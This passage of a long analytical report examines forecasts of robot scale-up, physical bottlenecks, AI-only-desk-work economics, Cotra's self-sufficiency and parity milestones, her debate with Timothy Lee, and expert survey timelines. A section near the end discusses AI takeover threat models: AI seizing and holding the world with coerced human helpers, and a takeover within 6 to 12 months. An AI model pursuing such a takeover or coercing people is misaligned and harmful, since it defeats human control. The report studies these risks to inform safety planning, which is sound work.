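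The process is much shorter if growth speeds up. If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the world reaches a billion robots in 4.6 years. If the doubling time halves only after every five doublings, reaching a billion takes 6.5 years.

Such growth would probably also require prices to fall. Todd assumes they would fall 20 per cent with each doubling of production, as happened with solar energy. Over 13.3 doublings, that would cut the price of a $100,000 robot to about $5,000. But he cites a range of 5 to 40 per cent for other industries, and at 5 per cent the robot would still cost about $50,000. In the conversation between Cotra and Lee, the slower forecast is that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

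### Delays that more intelligence cannot remove

Several delays would remain even if AI could design robots and factories instantly. Nobody has measured how short most of them could become, so the minimum times below are rough judgements.

| Delay | Likely minimum | Who expects less delay, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Physical tests that must follow one another | Months for most parts, years for long-term durability | MacAskill and Moorhouse: simulation and better-chosen experiments |
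| Building factories and power stations | About a year | Binder: cheaper, short-lived equipment |
| Mines and specialised parts | Months for parts, years for mines | Davidson and Hadshar: substitutes and better mining |
| Undocumented shop-floor knowledge | Months to a few years | Davidson and Hadshar: AI that observes workers |
| Safety approval | Years under present practice | MacAskill and Moorhouse: competition between countries |
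| Raising capital | Months once robots are profitable, years before that | MacAskill and Moorhouse: very high returns |

To test whether a robot joint will last five years, a manufacturer can run it faster or hotter than normal, but this may miss faults that appear only with age. Testing a thousand joints at once reveals rare early failures but doesn't make the joints age any faster. A company could sell robots before the long tests finished and replace the parts that failed, as long as the failures weren't dangerous.

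MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that building a power station or high-tech factory takes one to three years without permits, though Tesla's Shanghai factory took only ten months. In their example, an automated factory takes two years to reproduce itself and three-quarters of the factories are used for this, so their number doubles about every 2.5 years. Converting existing factories would delay the point at which construction time limits growth, and robots that build through the night could shorten construction.

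**Materials.** A billion robots of 80 kilograms would weigh 80 million tonnes, less than the cars the world makes in a year, so bulk materials shouldn't limit production of the first billion. A much larger expansion might run short of easily mined metal. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that raising world energy use 100-fold with solar power would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times the known and estimated deposits. They expect better mining or substitutes to make up the shortfall, because ordinary rock contains far more copper in low concentrations.

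Davidson and Hadshar add that resource shortages have never capped economic growth. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder also denies that scarce raw materials are a hard barrier. But past economies usually had decades to find substitutes before demand doubled. Mines and refineries take years to build, so temporary shortages could slow an economy that would otherwise double every year, even if the Earth contains enough of every material.

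An experienced machinist can hear when a cutting tool is going blunt, but the factory's manuals may not mention the sound. Davidson and Hadshar imagine workers wearing cameras, which would help AI record much of this kind of knowledge, though what a worker feels through her hands would be harder to capture. Some problems also appear only when a new production line starts running, so AI would have to solve them on site, one after another.

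MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that permits could slow construction, but they think the economic and military disadvantages of delay would push governments to relax the rules. A single country that waived its rules and grew as fast as possible could soon have most of the world's industry. Binder expects output to double about once a year even under heavy regulation, and he considers restraint unstable because countries compete. Waymo's slow spread suggests that machines working among the public will take longer to win approval. Robots inside fenced-off factories pose less risk to strangers, so an industrial explosion could begin before household robots were approved.

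**Capital.** At today's price of about $100,000 each, a billion robots would cost $100 trillion, roughly three times what the United States produces in a year. If prices fell by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production, the total would be less than $8 trillion. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect investors to provide the money readily, because a robot that worked five times the hours of an employee paid $50,000 a year would pay for itself in less than six months. That return depends on robots already working as well as people, so money is likely to be scarcest earlier, while robots are expensive, clumsy and unprofitable.

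None of these delays clearly has to last decades. But together they could take more than ten years if they came one after another, for example if manufacturers waited for long safety tests to finish before ordering parts and building factories.

### When AI can do only desk work

If robots arrive much later than knowledge-work AI, the economy will for some years have plenty of cognitive labor but a shortage of physical labor. Korinek and colleagues model such an economy up to 2030. In their scenarios, robots don't improve rapidly, and AI directly affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work). They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

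| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Total output (GDP), compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in all other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
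| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Even in the extreme scenario, AI does only about half of today's cognitive work, which falls well short of fully deployed knowledge-work AI. Growth of 15.4 per cent a year would still be more than seven times the 2 per cent assumed in the model without AI.

Pay rises outside the cognitive occupations because AI makes cognitive work cheaper, which increases the demand for physical work. In Anthropic's example, faster designs and permits would lead to more construction projects and more jobs for builders. A software engineer can't quickly become an electrician, so the shortage of manual workers lasts even while many office workers are unemployed.

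Physical work also limits how much cheap cognitive work can raise economic output. In the model, cognitive work accounts for about 37 per cent of the cost of the economy's output. If it became free and nothing else changed, output would rise by only about 60 per cent, assuming an elasticity of 0.5. Further growth would have to come from people moving into other occupations, more machines or better technology.

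How well workers do depends heavily on how quickly the supply of capital (machines and buildings) grows. In the main version of the extreme scenario, average pay is 9.7 per cent higher than without AI, but workers' total income hardly changes, so nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital. If the supply of capital responds only weakly to higher returns, average pay is 9.2 per cent lower than without AI, and if it is unlimited at the current rate of return, average pay is 30.1 per cent higher.

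Economists who reviewed the model disagreed about its assumptions. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment. More than one thought it may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The model also treats manual jobs as not directly affected by AI, so it leaves out the AI-directed labour that Davidson and Hadshar describe. If AI made each builder much more productive, output could grow faster, but builders might be less scarce and their pay might rise less.

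A lasting shortage of manual workers would give companies a stronger reason to develop robots. If pay for a $50,000 manual job rose by a third, as in the extreme scenario, a robot that could do the job would save its owner about $17,000 more a year. Some clumsy or expensive robots that would lose their owners money today would then be worth buying, and their sales could pay for the prototypes, recordings and factories needed to make better ones.

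## Milestones defined by removing the humans

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, tries to avoid the word "AGI". In January 2026, after the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, she used her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to propose a different milestone, self-sufficient AI. This is a population of AI systems, together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

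Cotra disagreed with Ball, partly because the model could not yet run a profitable vending machine, but she didn't think the word was worth arguing about. People interpret phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" in very different ways, but they are less likely to misunderstand a question about whether the power stations would still be running if nobody were alive.

### What self-sufficiency requires

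To keep running, the AI would first need robots to repair and eventually replace pumps, cables and buildings as they wore out. Making more copies might be easy at first, because the AI could compress itself into smaller models and fit more of them on the same chips. Once it could compress itself no further, it would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations for them. As it kept growing, it would need new science to solve further problems, such as exhausted materials, pollution from its own factories and geomagnetic storms.

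Knowledge-work AI could plan all this but not replace a pump. A robot with general physical capability could replace the pump, but it might not be able to redesign a chip when a material ran out. AI with both abilities would still fail if too few robots were in place. In Cotra's example, people still build and maintain the power stations. If the people all died, the AI might not be able to build enough robots before the grid failed, though it might find a creative solution.

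Self-sufficiency therefore depends on deployment as well as ability. Morris and colleagues wanted to keep deployment out of the definition of AGI, but Cotra includes it on purpose. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years. The industry sells little directly to consumers and adopts new technology readily, and an AI company could take over the work of a supplier that was slow to automate. Anyone who expects a much longer delay disagrees with her about what will happen.

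In January she thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She chose the milestone partly because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In April 2026 Cotra added three thresholds that apply to any sector of the economy, again in Planned Obsolescence. She begins by noting that modern farms have far more machinery than medieval ones, but if nobody could do any farm work, the machines would stand idle and the harvest would be zero, as it would have been in the year 1000.

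A sector reaches adequacy when AI and machines can produce something, however little, without people. It reaches parity when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output. If Y(H, A) is the output of people and AI working together, the conditions are:

- Adequacy: Y(0, A) > 0
- Parity: Y(0, A) > Y(H, 0)
- Supremacy: Y(0, A) > Y(H, A)

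Suppose that a country's bakeries make 100 tonnes of bread a day, and that the bakers could make 60 tonnes without AI or robots. With invented figures for later years, the sector might develop like this:

| Stage | People and AI together | AI alone | People alone | Effect of removing the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 60 | −100% |
| Adequacy | 110 | 3 | 60 | −97% |
| Parity | 150 | 70 | 60 | −53% |
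| Beyond parity | 200 | 160 | 60 | −20% |
| Supremacy | 300 | 320 | 60 | +7% |

At parity, the bakeries would still lose more than half their output without people, because the bakers remain better at some of the work. At supremacy, the bakeries would make more bread without the bakers, because explaining things to them and waiting for their decisions reduces output by more than their work adds.

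Computers reached supremacy in chess years ago. Someone who wanted to win as many games as possible on a fixed budget would use computers alone, because they would easily beat teams of people and computers. A person with a computer can still draw against another computer by following their own computer's advice on every move, but the person contributes nothing. Chess is an unusually easy case because it has fixed rules and involves no physical work.

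Cotra's own farming example shows a weakness in parity. She thinks yields would fall by well over 90 per cent if farmers lost all their machines. Machines that could bring in a tenth of today's harvest without farmers would therefore already be at parity, even though losing the farmers would still cause a famine. Redwood Research avoids this problem by comparing the loss of all the people with a return to the AI of 2020. Farmers had tractors in 2020, so under this definition the machines would have to do better alone than farmers with ordinary modern equipment.

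### Six milestones and their dates

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and AI production, the two sectors she expects to set the pace for the rest. AI production covers chips, chip factories and their machines, power stations, and everything else needed to make and run AI. Redwood Research reports her median dates for the two parity milestones. She describes the timing of the other milestones relative to these two or in looser terms.

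| Milestone | What would happen without people | When Cotra expects it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research adequacy | Research would continue, perhaps extremely slowly | Within a couple of years of April 2026 |
| AI research parity | Research would slow, but less than it would without AI | Early 2030 |
| AI research supremacy | Research would speed up | Within a year of research parity |
| AI production adequacy | Some new chips and power stations would still appear | Before production parity |
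| AI production parity | Production would fall, but less than it would without AI | Mid-2032 |
| AI production supremacy | Production would rise | After production parity |

Production adequacy is slightly weaker than self-sufficiency. If 20 per cent of the chips and machines wore out each year and the AI could replace only 3 per cent, output without people would be above zero, but the stock would halve in less than four years. A chip factory might run without its own staff but depend on spare parts from factories that people run, so it would pass a test that removed only its own workers but fail one that removed everybody.

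Production parity is more demanding than self-sufficiency, at least in Redwood Research's version, because the AI would have to outproduce today's human workforce. A median of mid-2032 for production parity is therefore hard to reconcile with the 50 per cent chance of self-sufficiency within ten years that Cotra gives in her debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee. She may have changed her mind, or the numbers may be rough.

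She expects production to follow research quickly because, at research parity, the equivalent of millions of researchers would be working on AI instead of thousands. The systems they built would probably need orders of magnitude less data to learn a new skill. These systems could then learn mining, electrical engineering, chipmaking and the control of robots. After that, she thinks, the main work left would be installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

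Installing the AI and building the machines involves most of the delays between designing a robot and having a billion of them. Cotra's argument is strongest for control and data, where faster learning would help directly, and weakest for durable hardware and construction. The order of the milestones is easier to defend than the two-and-a-half-year gap between the parity dates.

Redwood Research points out that the gap between two median dates usually overstates the typical wait. For example, two successive steps might each have a 60 per cent chance of taking one year and a 40 per cent chance of taking ten. Each step has a median of one year, but the median for both together is eleven, because there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one step takes ten years. Subtracting the first step's median from the combined median gives ten years, although the second step will probably take only one.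 Cotra's dates are therefore compatible with a median wait of well under two and a half years between the two parities.

Choosing a stricter threshold for research changes the forecast less than switching from research to production. Redwood Research gives a 30 per cent chance of research parity by the end of 2028. It gives around a 26 per cent chance that research will be so automated by then that losing all the people would slow it by only about 5 per cent. Its medians are about a year later than Cotra's for research and over two years later for a version of production that includes winning wars.

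### How near AI research is to the thresholds

In April Cotra thought AI was very close to adequacy at AI research but had probably not reached it. She expected huge teams of AI agents to get catastrophically stuck within weeks if they replaced all the human researchers. She would not have been shocked to be wrong, since tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance AI a little over several years.

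METR's later study of Anthropic allows a rough comparison with parity. If AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the 1.9-fold acceleration, as METR estimates, losing the AI would slow progress by nearly 40 per cent, or by more if the help AI already gave researchers before October 2025 is included. Parity would require that losing every researcher slow progress by less than losing the AI.

METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part in the research, according to The Indian Express. Thezvi reports that Cotra read the report as showing that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold measures how much faster people and AI work together, so a company could cross it before AI could do any research alone.

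In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that popular forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If such messy work is what stops AI agents from doing research alone, adequacy may be further away than Cotra thinks.

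More recently, Cotra has underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15, as she recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. By spring, METR had already measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours. This doesn't answer Naam, because he doubts that METR's tasks resemble real research.

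### The debate with Timothy B. Lee

Cotra and Lee debated AI self-sufficiency in the magazine Asterisk. Lee sees a less than 10 per cent chance that it will happen within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never will. His median estimate is 50 years.

If Cotra is right that software is the main obstacle, and good enough software arrived within ten years, there might already be many robots for it to run. She asked Lee whether steady doublings in the production of good robots would justify extending the trend, as people do with solar panels. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production is under way, but said that durability does not improve predictably. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two and need repairs within days, while a human body heals itself and can work for decades. He compared robots to aircraft, which outperform birds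 in some ways. Engineers still cannot build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch, he said.

Without people, robots would have to keep each other running, though they would no longer have to be cheaper than human workers. If a robot broke down after every seven days of work and another needed one day to fix it, repairs would take up about a seventh of the fleet's working time. If each repair took eight days, the fleet would gradually stop. Lee accepts that quality and quantity can partly make up for each other. Cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most jobs, though the world's machines might need bigger knobs.

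**Tacit knowledge.** Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that are hard to write down. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on this work because the work is profitable. She adds that a generally capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

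Lee's example is less damaging if automation comes gradually, because the AI would already be running many of the machines when the people disappeared. Rare faults would still be a serious problem. An AI could run a factory for years without seeing a failure that an experienced engineer would recognise, and if it happened after the people were gone, the AI would have to solve it before its spare chips ran out.

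Collier suggested that a chip factory that could run itself would be enormously valuable. Lee was unsure, because a factory without staff saves on wages but may not make chips faster. He assumed that machines already do most of the routine work and that people mainly do repairs. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more factories. She expects demand for AI chips to outgrow what the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC can supply, and the United States is short of trained workers. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but thought the main obstacle might be the same undocumented knowledge.

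Cotra's argument explains why companies would automate most of the work better than why they would automate the last of it. A thousand remaining specialists paid $100,000 each would cost $100 million a year, which is very little for an industry that spends hundreds of billions. A company would replace them only if they slowed production or were too hard to find. Self-sufficiency requires that machines replace all of them, or at least be ready to.

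Chip factories depend on the rest of the economy for metals, chemicals and transport, so Collier asked where the AI industry ends. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the many small jobs that nobody would automate separately, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. Lee expects people to keep doing the last 1 to 5 per cent of many jobs. If a mine in Chile needs a person for even 1 per cent of the work, someone still has to be there.

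Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI civilisation would need before it became fully self-sufficient. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions. He accepts that AI could run a whole society by directing people through cameras and earpieces ten years or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would refuse.

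**Routes without robots.** Cotra thinks self-sufficiency might arrive before good humanoid robots do. A superintelligence might direct people and robots in laboratory research that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee thinks that enough smart AI would probably find a way eventually, but that a new technology of this kind could take decades. They disagree here about what superintelligence could discover and how fast, and robot sales aren't evidence for either view.

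Over the next two or three years, Cotra would watch the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids produced and the results of general-purpose robot models. If those models stopped improving, she would expect the robot route to take longer. Over the same period, Lee would watch the number, abilities, cost and repairability of humanoids. He would take a rapid rise in their numbers as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good.

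If specialised robots spread through chip factories and power stations but companies bought few humanoids, Cotra would count this as progress, because machines would be doing more of the work. Lee would see it as a sign that people still had an essential role that AI could not easily take over. Counting how many people the system still needs would help show who is right, because Lee's view implies that the number will stop falling well above zero.

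### Cases that strain the definitions

Nobody can test for these milestones by actually removing the humans. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots are common, and a few people still do odd jobs throughout the industry, but nobody is sure whether those people are essential or just convenient. Research adequacy may be harder still to recognise, because no company will hand its research to AI when AI can only just do it.

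She wants someone to map the whole AI industry and record what people and machines do at each stage. She guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, and she would track how that number falls. The total alone could be misleading, because a thousand people who follow instructions through an earpiece are easier to replace than a thousand who know how to repair a lithography machine.

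AI could also have every necessary ability without anyone deploying it widely enough. If the law required human crews at every power station, the AI would not be self-sufficient by Cotra's definition, however good its robots were. If the crews were lost, the AI would survive only if it could move robots into the power stations before the electricity failed. A country with thousands of suitable robots in nearby warehouses would be much closer to self-sufficient AI than one with only the designs for them.

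Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and hold it while still relying on people for key physical tasks. If AI needed only a few hundred people, a small group of willing or coerced helpers would be enough. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks a takeover could be possible within 6 to 12 months. Robots could hardly be running mines and chip factories by then, so an AI that took over on that schedule would almost certainly still depend on human labour. Cotra warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safety measures in place.

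### Disagreements that "AGI" hides

Before the debate, Lee had written that he would not be surprised if AI had the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years, and Cotra expects much the same. They might have given similar dates for "AGI" if the term covered only cognitive work. But their forecasts for self-sufficiency are about 40 years apart, and nearly all of that gap comes from their different views on robots, repairs, undocumented knowledge and the pace of construction.

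People who think AGI has already arrived can disagree just as widely. One may believe today's models need only better robots to run the world's mines and power stations, while another may believe the models are excellent office tools and will remain so for decades. Cotra expects many people who say "we already have AGI" to find her ten-year forecast for self-sufficient AI absurd.

The definition also matters more as the dates get closer. Cotra says that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the time they forecast. Counting from April 2026, for example, she expected research adequacy in about two years, research parity in a little under four, and production parity in a little over six.

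## What forecasters say when asked about each milestone separately

AI Impacts, a research group, has run four surveys since 2016 asking AI researchers when machines will be able to do everything that human workers do. It asks some of them about tasks and others about occupations, and the two groups' answers differ by more than half a century.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on an October 2023 survey answered by 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. In the survey, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists "when all occupations are fully automatable", and an occupation is fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human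 workers". Both questions ask respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore any advantage that comes only from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked each respondent only one of the two questions, chosen at random. The 1,714 people who answered about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The 774 who answered about full automation of labour (FAOL) gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2116. Because of the random assignment, the gap can't be due to one group containing, for example, more roboticists.

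The next survey, conducted in December 2024 but published only in September 2026, showed the same pattern. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that the results, from 1,580 researchers, were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents staff of the leading AI companies, which now publish less in these venues. The answers predate the progress of 2025 and 2026.

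| Survey | HLMI (50% chance) | FAOL (50% chance) | Gap | Wait for FAOL divided by wait for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The gap between HLMI and FAOL has almost halved since 2022, but only because researchers now expect both sooner. They still expect FAOL to take about four times as long as HLMI, so there is no sign that they now see the two as the same event.

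### Why the two answers should be close

An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task in a hospital better and more cheaply than people, human surgeons would seem to be unnecessary. FAOL is even slightly easier in one respect, because its wording requires only that suitable machines "could be built" for each occupation. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know what explains it.

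*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the gap as a framing effect, meaning that people answer the same question differently when the wording changes. But the review quotes the wrong definition of HLMI, describing it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That definition comes from an older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), in which experts gave even odds of such a machine around 2040 to 2050. Under that definition, the gap would need little explanation, since doing most jobs adequately is much easier than doing all of them better and more cheaply.

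### Testing the explanations

The order of the questions probably affects the answers a good deal. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then think of an occupation they expect to be among the last to become automatable, and estimate when it will be. They therefore answer about all occupations just after picturing one of the hardest to automate. The survey doesn't ask the HLMI group to think of the hardest task, so many of them may picture a typical one.

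This could change the answer considerably. If a respondent thinks of ten difficult occupations and gives each an independent 80 per cent chance of being automatable by 2047, the chance that all ten will be is only about 11 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to "every task", but the HLMI respondents were not prompted to do it.

Another difference is that only the HLMI question asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so FAOL respondents may have allowed for wars or other disasters. This is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap between the two forecasts, because they are already far apart at 10 per cent. HLMI reaches that level in 2027 and FAOL in 2037, which are 4 and 14 years after 2023. A 20 per cent chance of disaster would hardly change the year in which a forecast reaches 10 per cent, and would separate the forecasts mainly in later years.

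The explanation most relevant to robots is that "occupation" makes people think of plumbers and nurses, while "task" makes AI researchers think of the things they test models on. If so, the gap would partly reflect a belief that physical work will take much longer to automate. The survey's other answers only partly support this. Researchers did put wiring a house and performing surgery among the more distant milestones. However, they expected machines to be able to fold laundry and drive trucks by around the mid-2030s, and to take longer to do the whole job of an AI researcher, which is desk work.

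The physical explanation would be stronger if respondents were thinking of surgeons and electricians as the last occupations to be automated, and weaker if they were thinking of judges and scientists. AI Impacts already tests its questions on people who think aloud as they answer, according to its *FAQ*, and could use the same method to learn what they picture when they read "all occupations".

There is also good evidence that answers to such broad questions are unstable. Half the survey's respondents estimate the year in which a milestone will reach a given probability, and the other half estimate its probability by a given year. For HLMI, this change of format alone doubled the forecast wait from 17 to 34 years. This is smaller than the fourfold difference between HLMI and FAOL, but here both groups were forecasting the same milestone.

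Forecasts for specific tasks don't match the broad forecasts either. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected dates for 32 tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, while the date for HLMI moved earlier by 13 years and the date for FAOL by 48. AI Impacts had already asked about 18 of those tasks in 2016, and by 2023 the expected dates for 15 of them had moved later, although the date for HLMI had moved 14 years earlier. Researchers may have been reacting to the excitement after ChatGPT's release more than working out which tasks remained.

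The last candidate is the statistics. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to each person's answers, average all the curves, and take the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent. The simplest curve of this kind is:

F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ)

F(t) is the probability that the milestone has arrived after t years, and θ sets how slowly the probability rises. Suppose one person gives a 30 per cent chance within 50 years and another gives 20 per cent. The curve reaches 50 per cent after 97 years for the first person and 155 years for the second. A gap of 10 percentage points at 50 years becomes a gap of 58 years between the two dates, although neither person gave a probability for any later year. The real fits use three answers and a more flexible curve, but FAOL's distant dates have the same weakness,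 since the given years usually go no further than 50 years ahead.

Averaging respondents' probability curves can make the forecast date sensitive to small changes in opinion. If 55 per cent of respondents expect a milestone within 50 years and the rest expect it in 300, the average reaches 50 per cent within 50 years. If only 45 per cent expect it that soon, the average does not reach 50 per cent until more than two centuries later. Curves that must eventually reach 100 per cent also cannot represent the view that a milestone will never be reached.

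The gap probably came mainly from prompting one group to think of the hardest occupation, and was then enlarged by curve fitting. Curve fitting can't have created it, because both questions go through the same procedure and the forecasts already differ at 10 per cent probability. So the 69 years shouldn't be read as a delay between two events. Nor is it an estimate of how far robots will lag behind office AI, because both definitions cover physical work and neither date is a forecast for knowledge-work AI alone.

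### How soon after HLMI machines would be far better than people

AI Impacts asked 282 of its 2023 survey respondents directly about the time between two milestones. They were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, then asked how likely it was that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would exist within two years and within thirty years after that. The median answers were 10 per cent and 60 per cent. A simple curve through those points reaches 50 per cent after 20 to 25 years.

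The typical respondent therefore doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly, even starting from AI far beyond knowledge-work AI. However, the question only loosely matches superintelligence, because "vastly better" is defined as vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. A machine that did everything as well as people for a hundredth of the price would qualify.

These answers make the FAOL date look even stranger. Adding 20 to 25 years to the HLMI date of 2047 gives about 2070. Adding medians is crude, but taken at face value, the results imply that machines will become vastly better than people at all professions about 45 years before they can do every occupation. The group's forecasts are inconsistent, but different respondents answered each question, so no single person need have contradicted themselves.

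Other random groups answered two related questions. The first asked about the argument that AI doing nearly all research and development would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of the 299 people who answered, 29 per cent thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24 per cent gave it about an even chance, and 47 per cent thought it unlikely. The second asked how likely HLMI was to make technology improve about ten times as fast within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 20 per cent and 80 per cent. Most researchers seem to have expected progress to speed up greatly eventually, but not abruptly.

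### Metaculus: one question with a robot and one without

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast future events and revise their forecasts at any time. It has two long-running questions about general AI, each with a list of tests that a single system must pass.

A "weakly general" AI has to do four things, none of them physical. It must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person in a typed conversation. It must answer Winograd questions, which depend on working out what a pronoun refers to, and do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. It must also learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play.

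The other question, about the first "general AI system", requires the system to pass a harder Turing test that lasts two hours and includes images and sound. The system must also score highly on exam questions from many subjects, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions.

In late July 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were August 2028 for the weakly general system (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the general one (about 1,900). Early in the year, the dates were February 2028 and July 2033, according to Wesney (2026) in *Futures of Intelligence*. The gap between the two dates shrank from almost five and a half years to a little over four.

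The four-year gap doesn't tell us how long the forecasters expect robots to lag behind, because the later question includes both a model car and a harder Turing test, and the medians don't show how much of the gap is due to each. The model car is probably one of the hardest parts of that question, since AI systems of 2026 could very likely handle the exams and programming problems already.

Neither question matches a milestone as defined here. A system could pass all four "weakly general" tests and still be unable to do any office job. The forecast date for that question may also depend on a technicality, because the question specifies the type of Turing test used in a competition last held in 2019. Building a model car demands precise assembly and would probably be very hard for the robots that struggled to insert a key. But the robot can do it at a familiar bench with every part supplied,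 so one that succeeded might still be unable to work in a stranger's kitchen.

### A panel asked only about non-physical work

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and also surveys superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of prediction. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This definition leaves out jobs such as plumbing and nursing, but it requires a higher level of skill than knowledge-work AI does.

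*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives a median date for AGI of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80), and even odds only some years later. The dates are for when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be well after somebody builds it.

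These dates are hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts surveys. In December 2024, the researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task, including the physical ones, by 2042. The panel was asked more than a year later about a milestone that leaves out physical work, yet it gave a date at least eight years further out. This is partly because of the skill level, but also because the surveys chose different experts and combined their answers differently. Such differences can easily shift a date by more than the difference between two milestones does.

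The experts on the panel also disagree with each other. When the institute asked them in 2025 how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous mathematical problems) by 2040, a quarter said at least 81 per cent and another quarter said 30 per cent or less, according to the *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* review. If OpenAI's September 2026 proof for one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, holds up and counts as a solution, the more sceptical quarter will have been wrong by a wide margin.

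Wesney cites a study of forecasts for 2022 to 2025 that found both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's dates are too late, but a weaker one than it seems, because the panel's definition concerns real jobs, where AI has advanced more slowly than on benchmarks.

### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. It now forecasts a series of milestones and revises the dates every few months.

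- An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.
- With a superhuman AI researcher, a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
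- Superintelligence, in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

No step in the chain requires a robot. TED-AI is closest to knowledge-work AI, though it sets a higher standard than matching an ordinary professional. The comparisons for coders and researchers resemble Cotra's parity threshold for AI research. In April 2026, she expected AI to reach that threshold in early 2030.

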